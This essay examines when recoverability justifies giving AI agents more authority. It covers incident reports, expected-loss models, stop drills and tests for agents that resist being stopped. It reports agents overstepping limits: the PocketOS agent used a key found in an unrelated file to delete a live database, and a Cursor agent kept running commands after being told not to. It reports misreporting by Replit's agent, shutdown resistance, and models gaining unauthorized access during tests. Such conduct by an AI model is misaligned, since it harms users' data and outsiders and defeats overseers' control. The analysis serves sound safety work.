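On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for a key that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

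Crane and Railway disagree about the key, which covered the entire account. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway's keys could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer keys limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that its process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious.

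Crane still has a point, because the narrower keys Abdelwahab lists limit where a key works but not which operations it permits. A key meant for managing the live project's domains, and limited to that project, might still have been able to delete the project's database.

Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A faster reaction or a stop button would not have saved the database, because the agent deleted it with a single request.

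Limiting the harm took much longer. Crane restored the most recent backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still charging them.

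More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told Crane whether it could recover the database. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab says the customer was "back up with all their data", but does not explain how the recovered database was combined with the bookings firms had entered over the weekend.

Some backups survived. Crane believed they were all gone because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume deleted them. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. He doesn't specify which copy the company used. Crane could not start the recovery himself, so how long it took depended on Railway.

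He could not have planned on it either. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that deletions requested through the company's API were immediate and permanent. A careful customer who had read the thread would have classed such a deletion as irreversible.

Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so the same delay on the API would probably have cut the recovery from more than two days to a few minutes. Railway added the delay to the API after the incident.

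### The television edit

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the finished episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized the report and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. TV4, the broadcaster, confirmed only a technical breakdown. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claims about AI as disputed.

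TV4 then investigated and concluded that the cause was "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI", according to Gil (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports the same finding. TV4 isn't neutral, but its investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, so this case should not count as an agent incident unless new evidence emerges.

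The case is still a useful comparison because the failed backup would have mattered just as much if an agent had deleted the files. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so editors could edit the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. The editors have to repeat most of the work, and the new edit will not restore the original.

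### Comparing the three losses

| | Replit | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deleted the data | AI agent | AI agent | A person, according to TV4 |
| Time to damage | Unclear | 9 seconds | Unclear |
| Time to notice | Unclear | Under 10 minutes | Unclear |
| Could a stop have helped? | Only before the deletion | Only before the deletion | Unclear |
| What came back | The database | The database, after more than two days | None of the finished edit |
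| Means | Replit's rollback | Recovery by Railway | Editing the raw footage again |

A stop helps most when harm builds up over time, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, which lasted for days. In the two agent cases, a stop could have helped only if it came before the deletion. Lemkin had in effect ordered one in advance with a code freeze, which tells an agent not to change anything. But the agent still had access, and only removing that access would have enforced the freeze.

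Crane describes another case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Crane was arguing against Cursor, but he adds that a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent.

### Competence, intent and recoverability

The PocketOS agent made an error of competence. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, though an agent's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The agent clearly made an error, however, because the volume it deleted held live data.

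The agent also went beyond its authority. It took a key from a file unrelated to its task, and Crane says its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this looks like a failure of integrity. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent meant to harm PocketOS, but it tried to finish a job by means its principal would have forbidden.

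Replit's agent is harder to judge. Lemkin accused it of lying about the rollback, and had complained the day before that it was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. But Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. If so, it might have given the wrong answer because it did not know about the rollback. Either way, Lemkin would have lost the database if he had believed the agent.

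Railway's two ways of deleting a volume show how recoverability can vary even when the agent and its mistake stay the same. A customer would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion if the agent had made it on the website, but no time if it had made the same deletion through the API. When Railway added the delay to its API, this mistake became much easier to undo, although the agent was no more competent or better behaved.

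By contrast, the television case shows that a person can delete a season of work without bad intent, and that a failed backup makes the loss permanent. Abdelwahab argues that people who notice they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. But he gives no figures, and Knight Capital's engineers made things worse in much the same way in 2012.

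Recovering deleted data is not a reason to trust the agent that deleted it more. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin said he would not trust Replit with further projects, even though the rollback had worked. He was much more positive about the changes Masad announced, which made it harder for an agent to reach live data and easier to repair any damage.

Each case also involved a false belief about recovery. Lemkin's agent told him that his data could not be recovered, when it could. Crane thought he had recent backups, then thought he had lost them, and learned days later that Railway could recover the database. Mastiff's backup did not work. A trial restoration could have corrected all three beliefs beforehand. Crane would have needed to test the loss of a whole volume, because restoring a few deleted records from a backup inside it would have worked.

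### Why published incidents cannot give a rate

Published incidents don't show how often agents delete data they should have kept, because they don't tell us the total number of such deletions or how much work agents have done. Gil mentions two reports from July 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Brazilian developer said it had deleted his entire production database, and the investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Two such reports in a month could mean that the model is unusually prone to deleting data, or that a great many people use it.

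Dramatic losses are more likely to become public than minor ones, such as a folder restored from the trash a minute later. Losses are also more likely to become public when the person affected has an audience, as Lemkin and Shumer did. But a company that loses its customers' data has good reason to keep quiet, so published cases probably leave out some serious losses as well as many trivial ones. The catalogue of incidents that Perez analysed has the same weakness.

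The share of losses that people recover is no easier to estimate. Both databases were recovered, but Railway may have tried harder because Crane had complained publicly to its chief executive. The customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier was told that the deletion was permanent. These cases don't show that hosting companies can usually recover a deleted database.

First reports also tend to describe the loss before anyone knows whether it is permanent, and some accounts are never updated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. But Crane wrote in his post that 30 hours was how long he had waited for an answer about recovery, and that his customers were already working again with an old backup. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page does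 mention that Railway helped recover the data.

*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gets both stories wrong. It describes an agent wiping out a whole company by deleting its code, nearly six months after PocketOS got its database back. It then blames another agent for the television loss, under a subheading that reports TV4's finding of human error. Anyone counting agent incidents from such articles would include one that probably never happened and miss that the data in another was recovered.

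A single incident can still reveal a gap worth closing. Before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee had explained to a customer that the API lacked the website's 48-hour delay. Railway's staff could see that the API should have the same delay without knowing how often agents delete databases.

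## How much delegation can recoverability justify?

In the worked example below, a more reliable way to stop an AI agent justifies delegating to one that misbehaves two and a half times as often. That gain disappears if even 2% of the misbehaviour comes from an agent that defeats half the attempts to stop it.

### The expected loss from one task

A simple rule is to delegate a task if its benefit exceeds the loss to expect from misbehaviour:

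delegate if b > p × L

Here b is the benefit, p is the chance that the agent misbehaves, and L is the average loss when it does. Recoverability affects L:

L = (1 − q) × [(1 − r) × c × T + R] + q × M

The part in square brackets is the loss when the stop works, and M is the loss when it fails. The table explains the symbols and gives invented figures for a task at the online shop.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
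|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit of delegating the task | $20 |
| p | Chance of misbehaviour | 1% |
| c | Damage per minute until the halt | $100 |
| T | Minutes from the start of misbehaviour to the halt | 30 |
| r | Share of the damage that people can restore | 90% |
| R | Cost of the repair work | $200 |
| q | Stop failure rate | 1% |
| M | Loss if the stop fails | $100,000 |

The benefit of delegation should be calculated after subtracting the effort of supervision. Tomašev and colleagues point out that arranging and checking a small task can take more effort than the task is worth.

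With these figures:

loss if the stop works = 0.1 × $100 × 30 + $200 = $500

L = 0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,495

expected loss per task = 0.01 × $1,495 = $14.95

The shop gains about $5 per task by delegating. The next table shows two ways of improving recovery and the highest rate of misbehaviour at which delegation would still pay.

| Recovery | Expected loss per task | Highest p worth accepting |
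|---|---|---|
| As above | $14.95 | 1.3% |
| Halt after 3 minutes instead of 30 | $12.28 | 1.6% |
| Stop failure rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | $6.00 | 3.3% |

Halting ten times as fast saves less than $3 per task, while making the stop ten times as reliable saves about $9. Failed stops account for $10 of the original $14.95, and neither halting faster nor improving repair after a successful stop can reduce that part.

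Speed matters more when a failed stop costs little. If M were $1,000, the expected loss would start at $5.05. The faster halt would cut it to $2.38, while the more reliable stop would save less than five cents. A company should therefore estimate M before deciding which part of recovery to improve.

With the original figures, delegation loses money once the stop failure rate passes about 1.5%. The seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested failed to stop in 3% to 10% of cases on average, depending on the kind of task, although the best of them nearly always stopped. A shop that used a model with an average failure rate, and had no outside way to stop it, would lose money on this task.

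When an action finishes before anyone can react and nobody can undo it, q is effectively 1 and L equals M. With a loss of $100,000 and a benefit of $20, delegation is then justified only if the agent misbehaves in no more than one task in 5,000.

### When misbehaviour and failed stops have the same cause

The calculation so far assumes that a stop is equally likely to fail regardless of why the agent misbehaves. That assumption is reasonable for an offline power switch, but not for a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation.

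Suppose the shop has the better stop, which fails once in 1,000 attempts against ordinary errors. But 5% of misbehaviour comes from an agent that resists, and that agent defeats half the stops:

overall stop failure rate = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02595

expected loss per task = 0.01 × (0.97405 × $500 + 0.02595 × $100,000) = $30.82

The shop now loses almost $11 on every task it delegates. The agent resists in only one task in 2,000, but those tasks account for 96% of the failed stops. Even if the stop worked on every ordinary error, the expected loss would still be $29.88.

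The shop could fix this with an outside stop that the agent can't reach. If that stop also failed only once in 1,000 attempts against a resisting agent, the expected loss would return to $6.00. The shop could also reduce the agent's access so that a failed stop would cost less. Delegation would pay again if that cost were below about $58,000.

The 5% and the 50% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either for agents in ordinary use. But the result also holds at lower figures. If a resisting agent defeats half of the attempts to stop it, delegation is no longer worthwhile once resistance accounts for 2.8% of misbehaviour.

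Recoverability is therefore only partly separate from intent. A principal needs at least two estimates of how often a stop fails, one for when the agent makes an honest mistake and one for when it resists, unless the stop works the same way in both cases.

### Why adding up trust scores misleads

A single trust score, calculated as a fixed weighted sum of marks for competence, intent and recoverability, is a poor way to decide how much authority to grant an agent. It could be good enough for a buyer ranking similar agents for the same job.

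The value of a reliable stop depends on how often the agent misbehaves, so no fixed weight for recoverability can be right at every misbehaviour rate. At a rate of 1%, the more reliable stop saved about $9 per task. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same improvement would save about nine cents per task.

When marks are added together, a high one can also hide a low one. An agent that scores 10 for competence, 10 for recoverability and 4 for intent has the same total, 24, as an agent that scores 8 for each. But the first agent may have earned its 10 for recoverability in drills where it cooperated, and its 4 for intent is a reason to doubt that it will cooperate when it matters.

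*When Agents Act Unwatched* follows one action through seven stages rather than adding up scores. The stages are permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation, which means letting people challenge the result. In its account, the path "breaks at its weakest missing connection", so a complete log does not make up for a checkpoint that comes after a payment has gone out.

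Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a framework in which teams that work with AI use a decision table to decide how much autonomy to give it. A team rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. If errors would be internal and correctable, an AI with top ratings on the other three points can reach the fourth and highest tier of autonomy. If errors could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, the same AI can't go above the second tier, where a person reviews everything before delivery. With a weighted sum of the ratings, a good enough record could offset the severity of an error. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates.

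Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also reject a single autonomy score. They propose "justified delegation", which means widening an agent's authority only as far as there is evidence that it is competent, stays within its permissions, reveals what it has changed and can return to a safe state. A more capable agent may then deserve less authority than a simpler one if its actions are harder to verify.

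### What a reversible trial is worth

The model leaves out the value of trying an agent on reversible work before committing to it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar choice about wild land. An owner can preserve the land this year and still develop it next year, but can't restore it after developing it. If the owner may learn more about the land's value, preserving it is worth something extra, even to an owner who doesn't mind risk.

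Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 tasks to delegate under a contract it can't cancel. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks and a 20% chance that it misbehaves in 4%, which averages 1.2%. Each case of misbehaviour costs $1,495, as in the first example:

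commit at once = 10,000 × ($20 − 0.012 × $1,495) = $20,600

Alternatively, the shop could first run 500 practice tasks on a copy of its database, at a cost of $5,000 for staff to check every result. The better agent would make two or three mistakes and the worse one about 20, so the trial would almost always tell them apart. The shop would sign only if the agent was the better one:

trial first = 0.8 × 10,000 × ($20 − 0.005 × $1,495) − $5,000 = $95,200

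The trial leaves the shop $74,600 better off on average, although the agent already looked good enough to hire.

Dixit and Pindyck later described an option value for business investments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to the earlier quasi-option value, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. In the example, it is the $79,600 that the shop saves on average by turning away a bad agent. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net value of waiting, which here is the $79,600 minus the $5,000 cost of the trial.

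*Metis AI* (2026) argues that ordinary expected-value calculations give too little weight to what a delay might reveal, because they treat each decision as a one-off. The rule b > p × L has this fault, so a principal who uses it for an irreversible step should demand a benefit well above p × L.

A trial helps only if its results arrive in time to act on them. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a version of this for AI planning. Being able to switch plans later adds value only if, before an irreversible outcome, the system observes something that changes its best next step. If the shop ran its trial on the live database and the agent's first mistake was to wipe it, the shop would learn about the agent's flaws only after losing the data.

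Trials also often miss rare behaviour. The resisting agent described earlier resists once in 2,000 tasks, so a 500-task trial has only a 22% chance of revealing this. The agent might also behave better if it recognizes that it is in a trial.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a trial, either. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. The pilot beats waiting only if the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. In this model the company learns to use AI better, which is not the kind of learning the shop is after, but the same condition applies. Tewari also repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision is a real option only if the company can still decline at the end. If, before the trial ended, the shop dismissed the staff who used to merge records, it might have no practical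 way to decline.

Staying able to recover also costs money. According to *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), an agent should keep a route back to its original sources when the expected value of using the route exceeds the upfront cost of keeping it. The same reasoning applies to backups. A version history that costs $50 a month is worth keeping if there is a 1% chance each month of an incident in which it would save $8,000, because the expected saving is $80 a month.

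### How delegation frameworks use reversibility

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats reversibility as a factor in deciding how to assign a task, what permissions to give and how to respond to a failure.

When one agent passes work to another, irreversible tasks need stricter "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. The framework also calls for "steeper authority gradients" for such tasks. This requirement is harder to interpret, because Tomašev and colleagues elsewhere describe a steep gradient as a source of error, since juniors may hesitate to challenge a senior.

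An agent can hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If a reversible task fails, the system may automatically give it to another agent, but if the task is irreversible and critical, the system must end it at once or refer it to a person. This will sometimes be too late, because an e-mail or payment may already have gone out.

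Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the principal's belief that an agent can do a task within its stated limits and intended purpose. Their framework treats reversibility as a property of the task, so an undo function doesn't make an agent more trusted, but it can lower the trust that a task requires. They also warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, which is a concern for any agent that has built its record on reversible tasks. They suggest separate credentials for different kinds of work instead of one score.

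*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Pauses the agent and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Approves or rejects consequential actions |
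| 5 | Observer | Uses an emergency off-switch |

The essay treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the same agent could work at any of these levels. As the level rises, the user loses ways to redirect the agent. At level 5 only the off-switch remains, so the stop failure rate matters most there. The essay considers level 4 suitable for work with many low-stakes decisions. It says the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions have no outside effects.

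It also proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. But the proposed tests measure how much help an agent needs from its user, not how well anyone can recover from its mistakes, so a certificate would need a separate recovery test to support the kind of delegation discussed here.

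An agent's level can also change with experience. Bara's framework requires three to eight working cycles without a critical error before each promotion, while any team member can demote the AI immediately. These rules are meant to resist pressure to keep delegating more. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) also treats autonomy as something an agent earns and can lose. In one example, a billing agent may answer a standard invoice question by itself if the records match, but may never waive a charge. The two tasks can look alike on the screen, and people can use success at the first to argue for allowing the second.

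*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) lets an agent act alone only if the probability that its action is properly authorized meets a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. The rule b > p × L gives a similar threshold, since the chance of proper behaviour must exceed 1 − b/L. That threshold is 98.7% in the first example, 96.7% with the more reliable stop, and 99.98% if nobody can stop or undo a $100,000 mistake.

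Such thresholds help little if the agent is supposed to apply them but doesn't. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested AI models on pairs of scenarios that differed in only one feature, such as whether an action could be undone. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting with tools than when judging an action described to it. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Software outside the agent should therefore block irreversible actions until someone approves them.

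### More tasks and wider access

Better recovery may lead a company to delegate more, which can cancel the reduction in harm. There is little evidence that an undo button makes people careless with agents, but a company can also deliberately expand delegation because the figures have improved.

Suppose the shop delegates 1,000 tasks a month, cuts its stop failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, and then increases the work to 2,500 tasks. The expected loss is about $15,000 a month before and after these changes. The shop's net gain rises from about $5,000 to $35,000, but customers who bear part of the loss may not be better off.

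Wider access is more dangerous. If the shop responds to the improved stop by giving the agent access to ten times as much, a failed stop might cost $1 million. The expected loss is then $15.00 per task, slightly more than before the improvement. Failed stops are a tenth as common but ten times as costly, and a shop with $300,000 in reserve would not survive one.

Many tasks may also go wrong together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models could lead to cascading failures. If 100 agents share a model and a stop command, one fault in the model could make them all misbehave, and a failure of the stop command could leave them all running. Engineers who can repair one database in an afternoon would then have 100 to repair.

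People seem to be giving agents more autonomy. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among agents its customers built, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic expects agents that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common. This evidence doesn't show that better recovery caused the increase in autonomy.

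### Losses with no clear limit

The model depends on M, which sometimes nobody can estimate. Suppose a failed stop usually costs $100,000, but one time in 1,000 the agent gets into other companies' systems and the failure costs $1 billion. With the more reliable stop, the expected loss is $15.99 per task, and delegation still pays. If the chance is one in 500, the expected loss rises to $25.99 and delegation no longer pays. Nobody can tell those two chances apart for something that has never happened, so the calculation can't settle whether to delegate.

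Taken literally, this objection would also rule out hiring people, who can do enormous damage too. It is strongest when an agent has wide access and acts faster than anyone can respond.

The best approach is to limit M from outside. The shop could give the agent access to only one database, or have the payment company refuse more than $2,000 in refunds a day. For robots and laboratory equipment, Zhu and Cai recommend emergency stops and physical safety locks that keep working even if the model or the network fails. Insurance and liability rules are weaker protection, because a company with $1 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage. If a principal can't limit the worst loss to something it could survive, it shouldn't delegate the task, whatever the expected value, even though it will give up some profitable work.

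### When other people bear the loss

The person who decides to delegate may not be the one who pays for a mistake. Suppose the shop pays for repairs and 10% of the loss from a failed stop, while its customers bear the rest. In the first example, the shop would expect to lose $2.98 per task out of a total of $14.95. With the resisting agent, it would expect to lose $4.54 out of $30.82. The shop would still make a healthy profit by delegating, even though the total loss exceeds the benefit.

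Counting everyone's losses makes the calculation correct, but it doesn't mean that everyone consented to the risk. The customer whose parcel went to the wrong address received none of the $20 benefit and never agreed to the risk. Zhu and Cai therefore treat affected people separately from the principal, and say that affected people need to be told what happened, be able to challenge it and have an institution that must answer to them.

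Such arrangements are hard to find in public documents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers and other public sources on agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, recovery in two and a way to challenge an action in one. The sample was not representative. Companies may also have procedures they don't publish, but customers can't use a complaints procedure they don't know about.

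Tomašev and colleagues add that thorough checking could become a luxury, leaving poorer users with cheaper, less reliable agents. They propose making checks mandatory for some kinds of task, such as payments and handling health data, so that nobody could skip them to save money.

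## What evidence would justify wider delegation?

A company should test whether it can recover from an AI agent's mistakes before using that ability as a reason to give the agent more authority. If the online shop stops its agent 200 times without a failure, it has good evidence that stopping the agent fails less than 1.5% of the time, which is roughly the failure rate at which the $20 task was no longer worth delegating. But this evidence applies only to conditions like those in the tests. It reveals little about an agent that resists being stopped, and it may no longer apply after the developer updates the model.

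### The claim to test

The claim is that better recoverability lowers total harm enough to permit giving an agent more authority, even if its competence and intent stay the same. Total harm includes harm to customers and other outsiders, whether or not the company pays for it.

A study meant to justify wider delegation can easily prove something weaker. A survey might find that staff feel safer with an undo button, but that feeling may not depend on how much control they have. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were about as willing to use a model they could barely adjust as one they could adjust more. A company can also have a safeguard that isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced software to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but that it did not run on some contractors' conversations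 until April 2026. Companies' opinions of themselves are no better evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a survey in which most organizations rated their security as strong, but only 12% said they could recover all their data after an attack.

Suppose the shop improves its backups and, in the same week, lets its agent issue larger refunds. If nothing goes wrong, the shop can't tell whether the backups helped or the agent would have behaved well anyway. It should change one thing at a time. It could run copies of the same agent with the same authority, half with the old recovery measures and half with the new ones, and compare the harm. Using copies keeps competence and intent the same. The shop should widen the authority of some of the copies with better recovery only after making this comparison.

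The shop has a strong case for the wider authority if those copies do no more total harm than the original arrangement did. Otherwise, it has to show that the extra benefit is worth the extra harm, including to the people who suffer it.

### Stop drills on live work

A stop drill should begin with a planted mistake, because starting with an order to stop would skip the slowest steps. A tester at the shop could create fictitious customer records and wrongly merge a few dozen of them under the agent's name. The tester then measures the time until staff have noticed the mistake and decided to act, and every job the agent started has ended. One manager knows about the drill and can call it off, but the staff on duty don't know about it. Some drills should take place at night and on weekends.

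In *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, Leach (2026) reports that several heads of corporate security described testing a kill switch and discovering AI services they could not stop at once. They had to isolate parts of the service one after another. These are anecdotes, and Rubrik, which sells recovery software, contributed to the article, but anyone can check the claim by running a drill.

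Live drills interrupt real work, so the shop should avoid stopping the agent in the middle of a refund until it has shown on a copy of its systems that a half-finished refund does no damage.

The shop should record how long each halt takes, not just the average. If it runs 59 drills and the slowest halt takes 12 minutes, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of halts under the same conditions take 12 minutes or less. If more than 5% took longer, the chance that none of them would appear in 59 drills would be below 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. To be equally confident about 99% of halts, the shop would need 299 drills.

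### How many clean stops are enough?

Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication might still be fairly common even if they had not seen one yet. If each stop fails with probability p, the chance of n clean stops in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend when n is above 30:

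95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

A stop with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. The limit rises if any stops fail, so the shop then needs more drills to support the same claim:

| Failed stops | Drills needed to support a rate under 1.5% | Drills needed to support a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 320 | 4,750 |
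| 2 | 420 | 6,300 |

At one drill every working day, 200 drills take about ten months and 3,000 take 12 years, so few companies will ever demonstrate a rate of 0.1% with live drills.

A good stop can also fail a drill by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, a third of what the shop can accept, it has only a 37% chance of passing 200 drills in a row. The shop should therefore decide beforehand how many drills to run and how many failures to allow. If the shop simply continues until it gets 200 passes in a row, even a bad stop will eventually qualify.

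The formula requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Two hundred stops on one quiet afternoon don't meet this condition, because they share the same server settings and alert engineer. If the shop runs ten drills on each of 20 days, and each day's drills either all succeed or all fail, it has effectively run 20 trials, and the upper limit is about 14%.

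A model update can change the probability of failure. If the developer updates the model every two months, the shop can run about 40 daily drills between updates, which supports an upper limit on that probability no lower than about 7%. Drill results for a stop that works outside the agent, such as revoking its database password, should remain more reliable after an update because the password works the same way. The shop would still need to check whether the new model starts jobs in places the old one never used.

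### When drills differ from real emergencies

Ordinary drills involve an agent that has no particular reason to resist. Suppose that a share s of real emergencies are unlike any of the drills. In the worst case, every stop in those emergencies fails:

upper limit on the overall failure rate ≈ s + (1 − s) × 3 / n

If the agent resists in 5% of emergencies, as in the earlier example, 3,000 clean drills with a cooperative agent support an overall limit of about 5.1%. Another 27,000 drills would lower it only to about 5.0%.

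A few tests against agents that are really trying to avoid being stopped would help far more. Given its 3,000 clean drills, the shop could fail in up to 28% of stops against a resisting agent and still keep its overall failure rate below 1.5%. About ten clean stops in these tests would support that. This assumes that agents resist 5% of stops and that the test agents resist as cleverly as a real one would, and nobody can be sure of either.

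To find out whether an agent resists being stopped, testers should give it a reason to continue. They could stop it just before it finishes a job that earns credit only on completion, or tell it that its replacement will pursue a different goal. They should also give it a way around the stop and, for comparison, run the same task without the incentive. If the agent stops less often with the incentive, drills without one overstate how well the stop works. Biyani and colleagues' models had no way around the stop and still failed to stop in 3% to 10% of cases on average.

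Testers can also run a separate test in which they order an agent to avoid being stopped. This is a good way to test an external stop mechanism, which should work whatever the agent tries to do, but it doesn't show whether the agent would avoid being stopped without that order.

Agents may still behave better if they recognize a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers still lack an agreed way to test whether a more capable AI would try to escape human control. AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Making tests look like ordinary work helps, as does comparing the agent's conduct in them with its logs from real work.

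Realistic tests can also harm people who aren't part of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

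Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Testers who give an agent a reason to resist should therefore first confirm from outside the test environment that it is isolated, and have a separate way to stop the test.

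### Restoring data without losing later work

A restore drill needs a planted mistake and some legitimate work that comes after it. The shop could take a copy of its database, merge 300 pairs of customers wrongly, then add 500 genuine orders and changes of address, some of them to the same customers. The engineers get the agent's log but not the tester's list of planted changes. The tester then scores two things:

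share of wrong merges removed = wrong merges removed / 300

share of later work kept = later changes that survive / 500

Loading the morning's backup would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and doing nothing would score the reverse. The shop needs high scores on both. It should also examine every failure, because a parcel may be going to the one address the engineers failed to restore.

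The drill should include the outside services the agent uses, or test versions of them. After the restoration, the tester can restart the agent and see whether it pays a refund again. Some drills should also begin with the loss of the whole storage volume. That test would have shown Crane what he could not recover by himself.

Dave Vellante, an analyst quoted by Faye, recalls that companies used to test switching to a backup system but not switching back. For the shop, switching back means returning the agent to work. Leach argues that a system is not recovered until someone has validated its behaviour, and that a company should decide in advance what evidence it needs to restore an agent's autonomy. The drill should therefore also time how long it takes to validate the agent and return it to work.

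### Can the agent reach the stop, the logs or the backups?

The shop can test this by giving a security tester the same access as the agent and asking them to disable the stop, change a log entry and delete a backup. The tester should use the official passwords and also search for forgotten ones, because the agent at PocketOS found its key in an unrelated file. A second AI agent could do some of this searching more thoroughly than a person.

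One successful attempt shows that the protection doesn't work against this agent, but a failed one proves less, since another tester might find a route the first one missed. The shop should repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool or changes its permissions.

The tester can check the agent's logs against a record the agent cannot edit, such as the database's own list of changes. If the agent's log leaves out even a few faulty changes, engineers who rely on it for a repair will leave those errors in place.

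### Widening authority in stages

Suppose the drills go well and the shop wants to raise its agent's refund limit from $50 to $200. It could randomly assign each return to an agent with the old limit or one with the new limit, both running the same model with the same recovery measures. Without random assignment, staff might give the higher limit to the agent handling the easiest customers.

A comparison like this measures common, moderate harm well but rare disasters poorly. With the figures from the first $20 task, a stop fails in only one task in 10,000. If the shop runs 2,000 tasks, it has an 82% chance of seeing no failed stop. It would then measure a loss of about $5 per task, when the true expected loss is $14.95. The shop therefore needs the drills to estimate how often the stop fails and the comparison to estimate everything else.

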